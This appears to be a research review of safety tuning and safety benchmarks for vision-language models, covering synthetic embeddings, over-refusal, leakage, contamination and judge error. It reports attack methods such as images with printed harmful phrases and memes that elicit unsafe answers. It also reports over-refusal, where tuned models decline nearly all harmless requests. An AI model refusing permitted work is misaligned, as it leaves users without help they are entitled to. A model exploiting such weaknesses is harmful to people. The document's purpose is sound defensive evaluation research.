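Zong and colleagues found an even larger failure. After supervised tuning on a text-only safety set, LLaVA refused every openly harmful written instruction in one test but still answered 85.1% of harmful requests about harmless images. The harm was clear from the wording of those requests, so leakage can't explain why this result differs from Hu and colleagues'. The two teams used different text data and counted unsafe answers differently. Refusals learned from text evidently don't always carry over to requests that include an image, even a harmless one.

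### SEA, or a picture that only the model can read

*SEA* keeps the text data and supplies each missing image as an embedding made for that text. Lu, Peng and colleagues (2025) reason that a training image doesn't have to make sense to people, as long as the model interprets it as the intended concept.

Suppose a text safety set contains the request "How can I get away with dodging train fares?" and a refusal. SEA turns this into an image example as follows:

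1. GPT-4o-mini finds the harmful phrase and replaces it, giving "How can I get away with this activity?"
2. The system writes two questions with target answers. The first asks what activity the image shows, and the target is a sentence about someone dodging a train fare. The second asks about the image's style, and the target is a style picked at random, which adds variety.
3. The image encoder converts a blank image into an embedding e. With the whole model frozen, gradient descent changes e until the model gives the target answers.
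4. The finished embedding joins the neutral request and the original refusal in the training set.

In the notation used earlier, where P is the projector, the third step looks for the e that minimises

loss(e) = −½ [log p(a₁ | P(e), q₁) + log p(a₂ | P(e), q₂)]

Here q₁ and q₂ are the two questions, and a₁ and a₂ are their target answers. During safety training, the embedding replaces the encoder's output, so the rest of the process can be ordinary supervised tuning or DPO.

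For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the search succeeded on 98.2% of 3,000 examples and averaged 24 seconds per example on a single RTX 3090 graphics card, or about 20 hours in total. When the team reworded the question about content, LLaVA still named the right concept 87.8% of the time. Qwen2-VL-7B did so only 69.5% of the time, so some embeddings work for one phrasing but not for others.

The table compares training methods for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The first column gives the unsafe-response rate on MM-SafetyBench averaged over its four versions, and the second gives the rate on the hardest version. The other two columns give results on tests of general ability.

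| Training | Average unsafe | Hardest version | MME | MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.7% | 62.8% | 1,486 | 30.4 |
| VLGuard | 5.6% | 11.2% | 1,304 | 22.6 |
| Text only, supervised | 13.3% | 37.7% | 1,157 | 36.0 |
| SEA, supervised | 1.9% | 2.7% | 1,114 | 31.9 |
| Text only, DPO | 24.9% | 52.8% | 1,433 | 32.4 |
| SEA, DPO | 10.0% | 23.2% | 1,463 | 30.1 |

The comparison between SEA and the text-only runs is the most direct evidence against relying on text alone, because both used the same 3,000 source examples. With supervised tuning, adding embeddings cut the unsafe-response rate on the hardest version from 37.7% to 2.7%. The MME score fell by a quarter, but it fell nearly as much with text-only supervised tuning. DPO largely preserved general ability but left many more unsafe responses.

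The size of SEA's advantage is less certain. Its training requests introduce the image as showing an activity or a product, and MM-SafetyBench uses similar wording. The model could have learned to refuse requests phrased this way, whatever the image contains. Harmless requests with the same phrasing would test this, but the main experiments don't include any. SEA also can't teach a model to recognise dangerous objects that the model misreads in real photographs, because the embedding contains only what the model already associates with the concept.

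Text-only training is far cheaper and can work well when the harm is clear from the wording of a request. When the wording is neutral, the model has to decide from the image whether to refuse, and the evidence favours including images in training, even synthetic ones.

### Safety gained and help lost

Over-refusal means declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. It needs its own test, since a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on a test made only of harmful requests. When Zong and colleagues tuned LLaVA on VLGuard without any ordinary examples, the share of XSTest's harmless questions that the model answered fell from 91.2% to 41.6%, but its average on standard image tests didn't change. Adding 5,000 ordinary examples raised the share to 80.8%, and 5,000 text-only examples did equally well.

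The choice of ordinary examples may matter more for other models. *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that LLaVA-1.5-7B kept its helpfulness after tuning on VLGuard mixed with LLaVA data, while InternVL2-8B became over-defensive and noticeably less helpful. The paper credits LLaVA's result to the LLaVA data matching the model's original training data, an advantage InternVL2 didn't have.

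Safety tuning looks much worse on a stricter test, even for LLaVA. In *Evolving Contextual Safety in Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) paired each harmful request with a harmless one that differs as little as possible. In one pair, the requests are for tips on evading taxes and for legal ways to reduce a tax bill. They tested LLaVA-1.5-7B before and after safety tuning with recipes like Zong and colleagues'. The original model answered at least 99% of the harmless requests in every category but refused fewer than 10% of the harmful ones. The tuned versions refused all the harmful requests but answered fewer than 5% of the harmless ones.

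A judge model gave the tuned models' refusals about 4 out of 5 for recognising the risk, explaining it and suggesting a safe alternative, but the models refused almost every request, including harmless ones. Newer models can avoid this. In the category of illegal activity, Qwen3-VL-8B refused 80.4% of the harmful requests and answered 95.9% of the harmless ones.

### Learning the wording instead of the harm

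Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) found in *Safety Mirage* that the wording of VLGuard's instructions is one cause of over-refusal. Requests that begin with "Share" appear only among the harmful examples, which are answered with refusals, so a student model can lower its training loss by associating the word with harmful requests. To test this, the team reworded harmless requests to begin with "Share" without changing their meaning.

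The table shows how LLaVA-1.5-7B responded after different kinds of training. The first column gives the share of VLGuard's harmful requests that the model answered unsafely, and the other columns give the share of harmless requests it refused.

| Training | Harmful, unsafe answer | VLGuard harmless, refused | Same, starting with "Share" | SPA-VL harmless, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 14.7% |
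| VLGuard added to LLaVA's data | 0.2% | 4.5% | 91.8% | 68.7% |
| VLGuard after LLaVA's training | 0.2% | 2.7% | 90.8% | 60.4% |
| Unlearning by preference (NPO) | 2.5% | 2.5% | 11.7% | 16.6% |
| Unlearning by representation (RMU) | 1.3% | 1.3% | 7.6% | 18.1% |

The two supervised models look almost ideal on VLGuard's own test. But when the opening word of a request changes, their refusal rate rises to over 90%, even though the image and the meaning stay the same. The same models also refused most of the harmless requests from SPA-VL (last column), so the problem isn't confined to requests reworded for the experiment. Chen and colleagues also found that reliance on surface cues makes the learned refusals easier to evade.

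Unlearning has been proposed as a remedy because it needs no example refusals for the model to imitate. NPO makes the model less likely to respond to harmful inputs as it did before, and RMU pushes the model's internal representations of those inputs towards random values. Both methods greatly reduced over-refusal and lowered VQAv2 scores by only one or two points. But after RMU, 94% of the responses to harmful requests were off-topic, and only 5% were refusals. An off-topic response does no direct harm, but it gives the user neither a reason nor a safe alternative.

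Another option is to change the answers in the training data. *When Helpers Become Hazards* (2026) describes MIS, a 2025 dataset in which each example has several images and the answers include reasoning, so that the model doesn't fall back on a bare refusal. Reasoning about what the images show could teach the model more than a stock apology would. However, adding reasoning to the answers doesn't remove cues from the requests, and the tuned LLaVA models explained their refusals well but still showed poor judgement about when to refuse.

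*ContraSafe-VL* (October 2026) changes the inputs instead. It pairs each written request with different images, so that one combination is safe and the other is unsafe, which is the contrast missing from VLGuard. Because the same request appears in both safe and unsafe examples, its opening word can't predict the right response, and the student has to use the image. The dataset also includes preference pairs that reward answers for being both harmless and helpful. Training on it improved recognition of combined harm in three model architectures and gave a better balance between safety and over-refusal, while preserving general abilities.

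## Generated test cases for safety evaluation

Models and image generators also made many of the tests behind these safety results. A safety test for a multimodal model needs pictures of things like weapons, injuries and forged documents, matched with requests that someone might make about them. Such pictures are scarce, and evaluators can't legally or ethically collect some of them because they show real victims or private information. An image generator can draw a fictional equivalent, then draw it again with one detail changed.

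In a mild example, a picture shows a swimmer at the edge of a pool, next to a sign that warns of shallow water. The evaluator can keep the request and change only the sign, to find out whether the model takes it into account. Two real photographs that differ in nothing else would be hard to find. The example contains the usual parts of a safety test:

| Part | In the pool example |
|---|---|
| Risk category | Physical injury |
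| Image | A swimmer beside a "shallow water" sign |
| Request | "How can I improve my dive from here?" |
| Judge | A model that decides whether the answer is safe |
| Score | The unsafe-response rate over many such cases |

Generated test cases are still subject to some legal and ethical limits. Many countries ban sexual images of children even if no real child appears in them. *SafeBench* (Ying, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a set of 2,300 generated test cases, leaves out some extreme requests for ethical and legal reasons, including malicious ones about national leaders. Generated tests therefore provide little evidence about some of the most serious harms.

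### MM-SafetyBench and its successor

*MM-SafetyBench* (2023) describes an early test that many later papers use. The test has 5,040 text-image pairs in 13 scenarios. GPT-4 wrote its 1,680 questions, and each comes with three images: a picture from Stable Diffusion, the question's key phrase shown as text, and a combination of the two.

The test grew out of an experiment with 300 harmful questions and LLaVA-1.5. The model tended to refuse when the image had nothing to do with the question and to answer when the image matched it. The proposed explanation is that a relevant image engages the connection between vision and language, which developers usually train on data without refusals. With an irrelevant image, the language model's own safety training has more influence.

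Ying and colleagues later kept the text fixed and compared six kinds of image. Pictures from their own pipeline, which redraws an image until it matches a detailed description, led to the most unsafe answers. This supports the idea that relevance matters. But a blank picture isn't a neutral baseline, because among the four irrelevant kinds, plain black images led to the most unsafe answers from CogVLM and the fewest from a version of LLaVA.

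By 2026, some defences had brought the unsafe-response rate on MM-SafetyBench close to zero. Zhang and colleagues, who paired harmful requests with similar harmless ones, built a harder successor called MM-SafetyBench++. They used a newer image generator, Qwen-Image, and expanded each key phrase into a scene description with actions, surroundings and objects. They report that the unsafe-response rate rose from 22.72% on the old test to 41.04% on the new one, and attribute the rise to better images.

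The lower figure matches the result for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the old test's Stable Diffusion pictures. The paper does not name the model for the higher figure. If it is also Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the figure is lower than one might expect, because that model refused an average of only 21% of the harmful requests on the new test. Both results can be correct only if the judge considered about half of the remaining answers harmless. That is possible, since a vague or mistaken answer can be harmless without being a refusal.

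The new pictures match their text better, with an average CLIPScore of 0.25 instead of 0.21. But the new test also has only six scenarios, compared with 13 in the original, and OpenAI's usage policy explicitly prohibits all six. Better images probably explain some of the rise, but the comparison can't show how much. A cleaner experiment would redraw the old pictures and keep the requests, scenarios and judge the same.

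A second version of the new test puts the key phrase into the scene, for example on a signboard. Printed phrases had been very effective at drawing unsafe answers from older models. On the original test, LLaVA-1.5-7B gave unsafe answers in 66.1% of cases with printed phrases, compared with 20.8% with generated pictures. Newer models often respond more safely when the scene includes the phrase. Qwen3-VL-8B refused 96.9% of requests about illegal activity with the phrase and 80.4% without it. One likely reason is that the words make the intent clear, which would mean that some pictures without words fail to convey it.

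### A pipeline that builds and selects its own tests

*MM-SafetyBench++* still needed researchers to design each step. In January 2026, Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Safety Benchmarking*, described a pipeline called VLSafetyBencher that does nearly everything itself. It uses four agents, which are language-model programs that can run code and other tools:

1. The preprocessing agent starts with about 300,000 images, of which 134,000 come from existing safety datasets, 106,000 from social media, 40,000 from image generators and 20,000 from general collections. It removes duplicates and poor images and sorts the rest into 20 kinds of risk.
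2. The generation agent describes each image, explains what could be harmful about it and writes a request. The harm may be in the image or the text alone, or it may come from the combination. In some cases the text misdescribes the image, to test whether the model notices.
3. The augmentation agent rewords requests and alters images, for example by cropping or blurring them, to make the cases more varied and more difficult.
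4. The selection agent tries the candidates on a group of models and keeps 4,000.

The last step uses a score for each candidate. If p is the share of models that give a harmful answer, then

separability = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

score = 0.5 · separability + 0.3 · harmfulness + 0.2 · diversity

Separability is 0 when all the models behave alike and 1 when they split evenly. If 90% of them fail, it is 0.47. Harmfulness is the average probability that three judge models assign to the answers being harmful. Diversity is higher for candidates that differ from those already chosen or come from a category with few cases so far.

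If harmfulness is roughly equal to p, the first two terms together are largest when p is about 0.6, so the pipeline tends to select cases that about 60% of models fail. These cases separate models well. Unsafe-response rates ranged from 2.2% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 72.2% for InstructBLIP-7B, a gap of 70 points, compared with 54 points on SafeBench and 40 points without the selection step.

The same selection makes the rates a poor estimate of how often models fail in ordinary use, because it favours cases that divide the models over cases that nearly all of them handle well. A model's rank could also depend on which models were used to choose the cases. The chosen set isn't guaranteed to be the global optimum that Zhu and colleagues describe, because the algorithm picks one case at a time and each pick changes the diversity scores of the others.

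Building the benchmark took 7.6 days, compared with months for a manual one, and cost $1.34 in payments for an outside language model. That figure excludes the 16 A800 processors used in the experiments. If all of them ran the whole time, they would have used about 2,900 processor-hours, or $5,800 at $2 an hour. The team checked the quality of 150 requests and found that 140 had the intended relation between text and image.

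### MME-Safety and its four labels

Shi, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *MME-Safety*, published in September, relied more on people. They gave each case four labels: one of nine risk scenarios, a severity from 0 to 10, and a separate "stealth" level for the image and for the text. Stealth describes how well each part hides the harm:

| Stealth | Image | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Harmful scene, with words that state the intent | Openly harmful request |
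| Medium | Harmful objects, with no explanation | The same request in indirect language |
| High | Neutral by itself | Harmless by itself |

The 3,801 cases are spread almost evenly over the nine combinations, so an evaluator can change how well the text hides the harm while keeping the image's level fixed.

To build the set, the team first screened the MM-SafetyBench pairs that use Stable Diffusion images and kept only 430 in which the image and text together conveyed the intended danger, about a quarter of the pairs if it started from all 1,680. Some of the rejected pairs, for instance, were meant to suggest tax evasion but didn't. A model that answers such a pair harmlessly may not have received the harmful request. The team also kept 129 pairs from SIUO, used GPT-4o to help create more, and had four annotators cross-check every case.

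They tested 17 model versions, counting a model with and without step-by-step reasoning as two. Selected results show the range:

| Model | Harmful answers | Refusals | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet, with reasoning | 11.9% | 75.9% | 86.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 11.3% | 78.0% | 85.1 |
| o4-mini | 15.3% | 71.9% | 84.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, with reasoning | 34.4% | 64.1% | 75.6 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 55.6% | 25.1% | 54.8 |

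Shi and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes final answers less safe, but the evidence for a large effect comes from one model, Llama-3.2V-11B, whose rate of harmful answers rose from 14.7% to 43.7%. The rate rose much less for Qwen3-VL-235B, from 11.3% to 15.3%, and for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 12.8% to 14.0%.

The stealth labels are more informative. When the text was harmless by itself, the share of relevant answers fell from 93% to 50.8% as the image became more neutral. Irrelevant answers will often be harmless, so a low rate of harmful answers to the best-hidden cases would be weak evidence that a model had detected the danger.

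### Keeping the harm out of the words

The pool example stops being a test of vision if the request mentions "this shallow pool", because a model can then give a warning without using the image. Hu and colleagues call this visual safety information leakage. If J is a safety judge, an unsafe case leaks when

J(text, image) = J(text) = unsafe

Leakage, where the text is unsafe even without its image, was measured in four existing multimodal tests using a version of Llama Guard that accepts images. In VLSafe, the model classified 91.35% of the image-text pairs as unsafe, and 91.08% as unsafe both as pairs and as text alone. The two figures differed by less than a percentage point in every test. The measure depends on a competent classifier, since one that ignored images would show leakage everywhere.

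To build the VLSBench test, Hu and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite harmful requests in neutral language. A filter removed rewrites that still revealed the harm or had lost the original meaning. Some images came from existing collections, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 generated the rest. Qwen2-VL-72B compared each generated image with its description, and images that didn't match were regenerated. After a final automatic filter and a manual review, 2,241 cases remained.

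The resulting test is much harder. GPT-4o gave unsafe answers to 3.4% of the cases in SafeBench and 6.2% in Zhu and colleagues' benchmark, but to 78.6% in VLSBench. The three teams also used different judges, and VLSBench counts an answer as safe only if it contains a refusal or a warning. An unsafe-response rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which test produced it.

VLSBench also reveals differences between training methods that score equally well on tests whose text gives away the harm in the image. LLaVA-1.5-7B responded safely to 14.0% of cases after supervised tuning on text alone and to 27.0% after preference training with images. For Qwen2-VL-7B, the rate was 67.4% after text-only tuning and 78.4% after tuning with images. But Qwen2-VL-7B started at 13.8%, so text-only tuning was enough for most of its improvement, which is surprising if the text in VLSBench doesn't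 reveal the harm. The model may have learned caution from text that carries over to images, or it may have become cautious about everything. VLSBench can't distinguish these explanations because it has no harmless cases.

Removing the image is a useful check on any such test. In *Safety-Aware Contrastive Decoding for Contextual Safety in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) did this with MSSBench, which pairs the same innocent request with a safe scene and an unsafe one. A model that always answers would score 50%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 52.29% with the real images and 52.27% with blank ones, so the images hardly affected its decisions. If a test's wording gave away the answers, a model could also get the same score with and without images, but that score could be high.

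Removing the image can also change how often a model refuses. On 200 VLSBench cases, Qwen2-VL-7B refused 1.0% of requests with the image and 19.5% without it. The additional refusals may have been replies that there was no image to look at.

### Whether generated images can stand in for real ones

A test without leakage can still mislead if models treat generated images differently from the ones people share. *Are Vision-Language Models Safe in the Wild?* (Lee, Jang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark of 50,430 cases built from real memes, with both harmful and harmless requests. Language models helped write the requests, so only the images are real.

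The tested models were more vulnerable to harmful requests when these were paired with memes than with synthetic images or images of text. Memes also led to more harmful answers and fewer refusals than text alone. This suggests that tests that use only generated images may understate the risk.

The comparison doesn't show that real images are more dangerous in general. Memes often combine a picture with a caption, a joke and a cultural reference, so they differ from a typical generated scene in many ways besides where they came from. An ordinary photograph of a street might not have the same effect. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in their own test, whose generated pictures may lack the subtle, untidy or culturally specific cues of real ones.

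Evaluators could test this directly by generating close copies of real photographs they can lawfully use, then giving the same models the same requests with both sets. If the rates differed but the models ranked in the same order, generated images would still be good for comparing models. Planted caption errors worked this way in *DetailVerifyBench*, ranking judges correctly but greatly overstating how many real errors they would find.

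### Harmless twins

Each harmful case should have a harmless twin, a case that looks similar but deserves an ordinary answer. MME-Safety shows why. Its overall score is

score = 100 · [relevance + (1 − harmful rate · severity) + refusal rate] / 3

with every quantity on a scale from 0 to 1. All its cases are meant to carry some risk, and a refusal normally counts as a relevant answer. A model that politely refused everything would therefore score 100, well above the best real model's 86.2.

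Zhang and colleagues avoid this by combining the share R of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share A of harmless ones that it answers:

contextual correctness = 2RA / (R + A)

This is the harmonic mean, which is low if either share is low. A model that refuses everything scores 0, and so does one that answers everything. The safety-tuned LLaVA models described earlier, which refused almost everything, scored about 6% on illegal activity. GPT-5 scored 60.2% on sexual content because it answered every harmless request but refused only 43.1% of the harmful ones.

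Testing on the twins can also reverse a favourable conclusion about a defence. AdaShield, a prompt that tells a model to examine the image and the request carefully before answering, cut LLaVA-NeXT-7B's unsafe-response rate on the original MM-SafetyBench pictures from 18.7% to 0.5%. On the new test, the same model with AdaShield answered only 11% to 29% of the harmless requests, depending on the scenario.

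The safe and unsafe versions of a test case can differ in the request or in the image. In Zhang and colleagues' tax example, only the request changes, so a model could tell the two apart from the words alone. MSSBench changes the scene instead, as does the pool example, where the sign changes from shallow to deep water. Both kinds of pair measure over-refusal, but only the second requires the model to use the image.

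### Keeping tests out of training data

A model may do well on a public test because its developers trained it on the same cases. This is harder to prevent when new tests reuse old cases. MM-SafetyBench++ takes its harmful requests from the 2023 test, MME-Safety includes 430 pairs from it, and Zhu and colleagues drew 134,000 candidate images from older safety datasets. A developer who excluded the new tests from training could still have trained on much of their content.

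Training data can also resemble a test without copying it. For example, SEA's requests resemble those in MM-SafetyBench. This similarity may raise a model's score on the test more than it improves the model's behaviour elsewhere.

Automated generation helps by making test cases easier to replace. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the weakest half of SafeBench, the gap between the safest and least safe models grew from 54.3 to 59.7 points. But they chose the new cases partly because they separated models well, so evaluators can't tell from a change in a model's score whether it had trained on the old ones. To detect such training, an evaluator could use one pipeline to make a large set of cases, publish a random half and keep the other half private. A model that later did much better on the public half than on the private half would probably have seen the public cases in training.

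### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Even a well-designed test gives the wrong rate if its judge makes mistakes. Let u be the true share of unsafe answers, d the share of those that the judge detects, and f the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags. Then

measured rate = d · u + f · (1 − u)

Suppose that 5% of a model's answers are unsafe and that the judge detects 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. The measured rate is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.25%, nearly twice the true rate. Just over half of the flagged answers are false alarms, because there are so many more safe answers to misjudge. If d and f are known, solving for u recovers the true rate:

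u = (measured rate − f) / (d − f) = (0.0925 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 5%

Evaluators can estimate d and f only from answers that people have checked, and small errors in f matter a great deal. If people check 200 safe answers and find that the judge flagged 10 of them, the estimate for f is 5%, but the real figure could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 9%. With a measured rate of 9.25%, that range covers very different conclusions:

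| False-alarm rate | Corrected share of unsafe answers |
|---|---|
| 3% | 7.2% |
| 5% | 5.0% |
| 7% | 2.7% |
| 9% | 0.3% |

False alarms also make differences between models look smaller. With the original judge, a model whose answers are unsafe 1% of the time would have a measured rate of 5.85%. The first model's true rate is five times as high, but its measured rate would be only 1.6 times as high.

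Papers usually report a judge's overall agreement with people, which isn't enough for this correction. Shi and colleagues compared GPT-4o with 35 annotators and found 92.2% agreement on whether an answer was harmful. If only 5% of answers were unsafe, a judge that called everything safe would reach 95%. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement and is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.72 for harmful content. Kappa is more informative but still doesn't separate missed harm from false alarms.

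SafeBench uses a jury of five small language models instead of one judge. Each juror is assigned a role, such as a wise elder, and judges the answer independently. The jurors then read one another's reasons and may revise their verdicts, and a majority vote determines the final verdict. The jury's agreement with human annotators (kappa of 0.89) was higher than that of the other methods Ying and colleagues compared.

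As with votes among teacher models, a jury helps most when its members make different mistakes. If five judges each had the error rates in the example and erred independently, a majority vote would detect 99.1% of unsafe answers and wrongly flag only 0.1% of safe ones. The measured rate would then be 5.1%, very close to the true rate. If all five made the same mistakes, the measured rate would still be 9.25%.

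Discussion among the jurors raised their average agreement with the final verdict from a kappa of 0.37 to 0.61. Agreement also rises when jurors who were right switch to a mistaken majority's verdict, so the increase isn't evidence of better judgement. The comparison with people is better evidence, but most of the requests it used are obviously harmful. All five jurors are text-only models, so in the pool example they would have to assess diving advice without seeing the sign.

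The judge that Zhang and colleagues used to grade refusals has a similar limitation. It receives only the answer, and its instructions require a score of zero for any answer that contains no refusal or warning, even if the answer is harmless. A useless answer from a model that misread the picture therefore gets the same score as dangerous instructions.

Evaluation choices can change results a lot. Part of MSSBench tests models as assistants that act in a physical setting. On the unsafe cases in that part, Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B responded correctly 0.5% of the time, while Liu and colleagues found 14.5%. The difference probably comes from the judge, the prompts or other settings.
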